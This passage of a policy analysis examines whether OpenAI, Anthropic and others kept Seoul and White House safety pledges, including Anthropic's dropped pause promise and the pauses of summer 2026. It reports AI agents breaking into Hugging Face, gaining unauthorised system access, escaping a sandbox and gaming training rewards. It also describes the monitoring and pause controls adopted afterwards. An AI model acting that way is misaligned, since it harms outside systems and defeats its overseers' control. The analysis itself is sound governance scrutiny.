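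At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below their threshold, with no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its requirements because of another company's conduct, even if its own model is as dangerous as before. The clause only permits this, so its adoption does not show that OpenAI lowered any safeguard. Anthropic had already introduced a similar exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024.

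The same revision moved self-replication and radiological weapons, both named in the White House pledge, to a lower category. Along with nuclear weapons, they became "research categories", for which OpenAI develops tests but sets no thresholds. OpenAI thought that its account of how self-replication could cause severe harm was not yet mature, and that it could not fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It also removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the problem needed society-wide solutions. These changes did not end testing on these subjects, and the pledge does not require thresholds for them.

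### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic kept this idea in later versions but dropped it in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

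*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the policy organisation GovAI, compares the company's old and new rules. The pause had always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Under that version, the company started from strict safeguards and could relax them if others did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from a lower level and adopts stricter safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

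Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it still promises at least its current protection against chemical and biological misuse, regardless of what competitors do. But it gave up promises about future models. It no longer promises security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, and instead recommends it for the whole industry. It also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

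Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The second reason was that the American government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to *Business Insider*. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

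Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could now publish a report concluding that a model's risk is unacceptably high and still justify releasing it. If that risk were above the threshold Anthropic had set for Seoul, the release would break its Seoul promise on stopping. Rewriting the policy does not break the promise, but it removed the rule that was meant to prevent such a release. Anthropic has not announced one.

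In its announcement, Anthropic credits its policy with helping to inform legislation in California, New York and the European Union. The announcement does not mention the Seoul pledge, even to argue that the new policy is consistent with it. This fits poorly with the account of Chayes and Chayes, who would expect a party that feels bound by a promise to defend its conduct in terms of that promise. Anthropic defended itself at length, but on the basis of its own policy. The timing fits the account of Downs and colleagues better, since the company gave up the promise as its models approached the thresholds and the promise became harder to keep.

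Anthropic offers evidence that a written rule can change what a company does. It had hoped that its policy would act as an "internal forcing function", and it reports that it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse because it had to meet its own standard. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic wrote this rule itself, eight months before Seoul, so the filters are not evidence that the government pledge had an effect.

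### The finding on four companies

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause if they approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The objection to OpenAI concerned its clause on rivals. A reviewer also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had weakened its own pause commitments.

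Anthropic removed a rule, while OpenAI added an exception and kept a separate rule to halt development of any model at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. The word "weakened" therefore describes both changes, but "voided" describes only Anthropic's. As Axios noted, the Institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel included several researchers who share that concern. A panel with other views might have given the companies more credit for what they added.

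All four companies signed the Seoul pledge, so signing did not prevent any of these changes. This cannot show that signers weaken their commitments more often than other companies, because Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published no promise to pause that they could withdraw.

The Institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on many well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The leading companies had thus moved from promising to stop on their own toward offering to stop if others did too. The reasoning resembles that of Downs and colleagues, since a burdensome promise is hard to keep when nothing restrains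 the others.

### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. On 4 August the British institute reported another incident, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both companies then stopped some of their work and published explanations, so readers can check whether they were keeping a promise to a government.

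In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also stopped research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and allowed each task to resume only after a review. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

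The second reason came from OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily".

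OpenAI continued the Astra training and evaluations that met the new security requirements but delayed many others. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, after the requirements were in place. Its 2025 framework, however, had stricter wording, which required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether the new requirements counted as those safeguards, and whether being unable to rule out a Critical rating was enough to trigger the rule. The framework also anticipated an update before any model reached the Critical level, yet OpenAI was still rewriting it eleven days after the warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

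Anthropic explained its pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It said the incidents had led it to suspend outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and to pause its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the same sequence.

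| Measure | Reason the company gave | Government pledge cited | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident, together with Astra's possible Critical rating | No | No |
| OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra | Its own framework | No | No |
| Anthropic's pause in hacking evaluations | The incidents | No | No |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training environments | The incidents | No | No |

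The table shows only what the companies chose to mention. Law may have mattered more than their statements suggest. California's SB 53 and the European Code were both in force by then, and OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 explaining how its practices align with both. This confirms the split that TensorFeed had reported. A company under investigation or facing lawsuits also has reason to present a pause as good judgement rather than a legal duty.

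The incidents alone could explain the pauses. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and another break-in if it carries on as before. The measures were still expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's system alerts safety staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time, and that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

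Anthropic had also tightened its practice before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It gave technical reasons, saying that staff could not check new environments fast enough and that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. This suggests that Anthropic would have done some of this work without a pledge or a public scandal.

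One part of the episode does resemble the information sharing that the White House pledge asked for. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure of its own sandbox escape prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. But the escape had a victim outside OpenAI, Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have had to disclose it even without the pledge.

The pauses also conflicted with another promise. Suspending outside evaluations made Anthropic's unreleased models safer to handle, but it temporarily stopped a kind of testing that governments had asked companies to allow. When Anthropic resumed, it asked outside testers to isolate their systems, state the limits of each exercise and monitor it continuously. In a later account, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, which shows that a company can carry out the tests it promised and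 still miss the danger they were meant to find.

### Why retreats are easier to count than restraint

Anthropic signed the pledge at Seoul and later dropped its promise to pause, so the pledge is not a guarantee against such retreats. The record cannot show how many other retreats it deterred. If managers at ten companies considered cutting a test and six kept it because they had signed a pledge, journalists would report four retreats, and the other six discussions would probably never become public.

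The opposite mistake would be to credit the pledge with preventing cuts. If none of the six would have cut the test without the pledge, it deterred nobody, but the public record would look the same as if it had. Internal emails, minutes or testimony from former employees could help show whether the pledge had an effect, particularly if someone had cited it against a proposal to cut testing. The whistleblower on GPT-4o described a rushed process, but Transformer's account does not indicate whether anyone at OpenAI raised the White House pledge.

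Case reports also favour dramatic changes, because the press is more likely to cover a company that removes a famous promise than one that halves its testing staff. The cases here come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most of their competitors, and a company can weaken an unpublished policy without outsiders noticing.

### The defence of revising frameworks

Companies have never presented their frameworks as fixed. OpenAI (2023) called its first version "a living document", and Anthropic used the same phrase in defending version 3.0. The Seoul text also provides for revision, since companies are meant to publish an update when their approach changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both published updates and gave reasons, so they complied with that clause.

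Revision can also improve a framework. The Future of Life Institute criticised Google DeepMind's retreat on pauses, but in the same assessment credited the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its coverage. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. A company that left its rules unchanged after 2023 would have kept gaps like this one.

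Williams and Freund make the best case for Anthropic's change. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it thought this would let less careful developers take the lead. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and offer something else in return. They had doubted that it would ever pause, so they considered the change a smaller loss than other critics did.

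In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk of its models. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund valued these commitments but noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the reports are independently reviewed only in narrow circumstances.

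Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The exception in the old policy weakens that accusation, but Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding.

The defence works better for a company's own framework than for its pledge to governments. Anthropic may rewrite its own policy, but a company cannot rewrite the Seoul text, which contains the promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk. It can still change the thresholds that define that level, because the pledge lets each signer set them. A revision is therefore a retreat if the new thresholds and safeguards would no longer stop a model that the old ones would have stopped.
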